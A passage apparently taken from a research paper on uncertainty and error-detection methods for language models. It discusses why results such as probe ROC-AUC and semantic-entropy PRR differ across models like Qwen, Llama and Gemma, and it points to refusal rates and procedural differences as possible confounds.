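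A reversal that appears in one model but not in others on the same questions suggests a difference between models. Examples include sequence probability on PopQA and the router entropy that worked differently in OLMoE and Gemma. On a task about judging causes, Qwen2.5-7B's probe in the study by Mehrafarin and Konstas had a ROC-AUC of 0.52, while all 25 of Llama's probes scored at least 0.71. But each model writes its own answers, so the data can also differ between models. If Qwen3-4B often answered PopQA's obscure questions with "I don't know" and assigned that reply a high probability, that alone could invert its sequence probability. The difference would then come from how often the model declines to answer, and excluding the refusals would remove it. A difference is good evidence that two models represent their errors differently only if it remains after such checks.

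Differences in procedure can be mistaken for any of these causes. In the first table, semantic entropy for Gemma 2 9B was slightly below chance on both TriviaQA and SciQ. Stacey and colleagues also tested it on Gemma 2 9B with these datasets and found PRRs of 0.60 and 0.49, far above chance. The model and questions were nearly the same, though one study used the instruction-tuned version and the other probably the base version. The prompts, sampling, labels or code must therefore account for much of the gap. Running both implementations on the same set of answers would show whether the code contributes, and researchers should do this before they attribute such a conflict to the model or the data.
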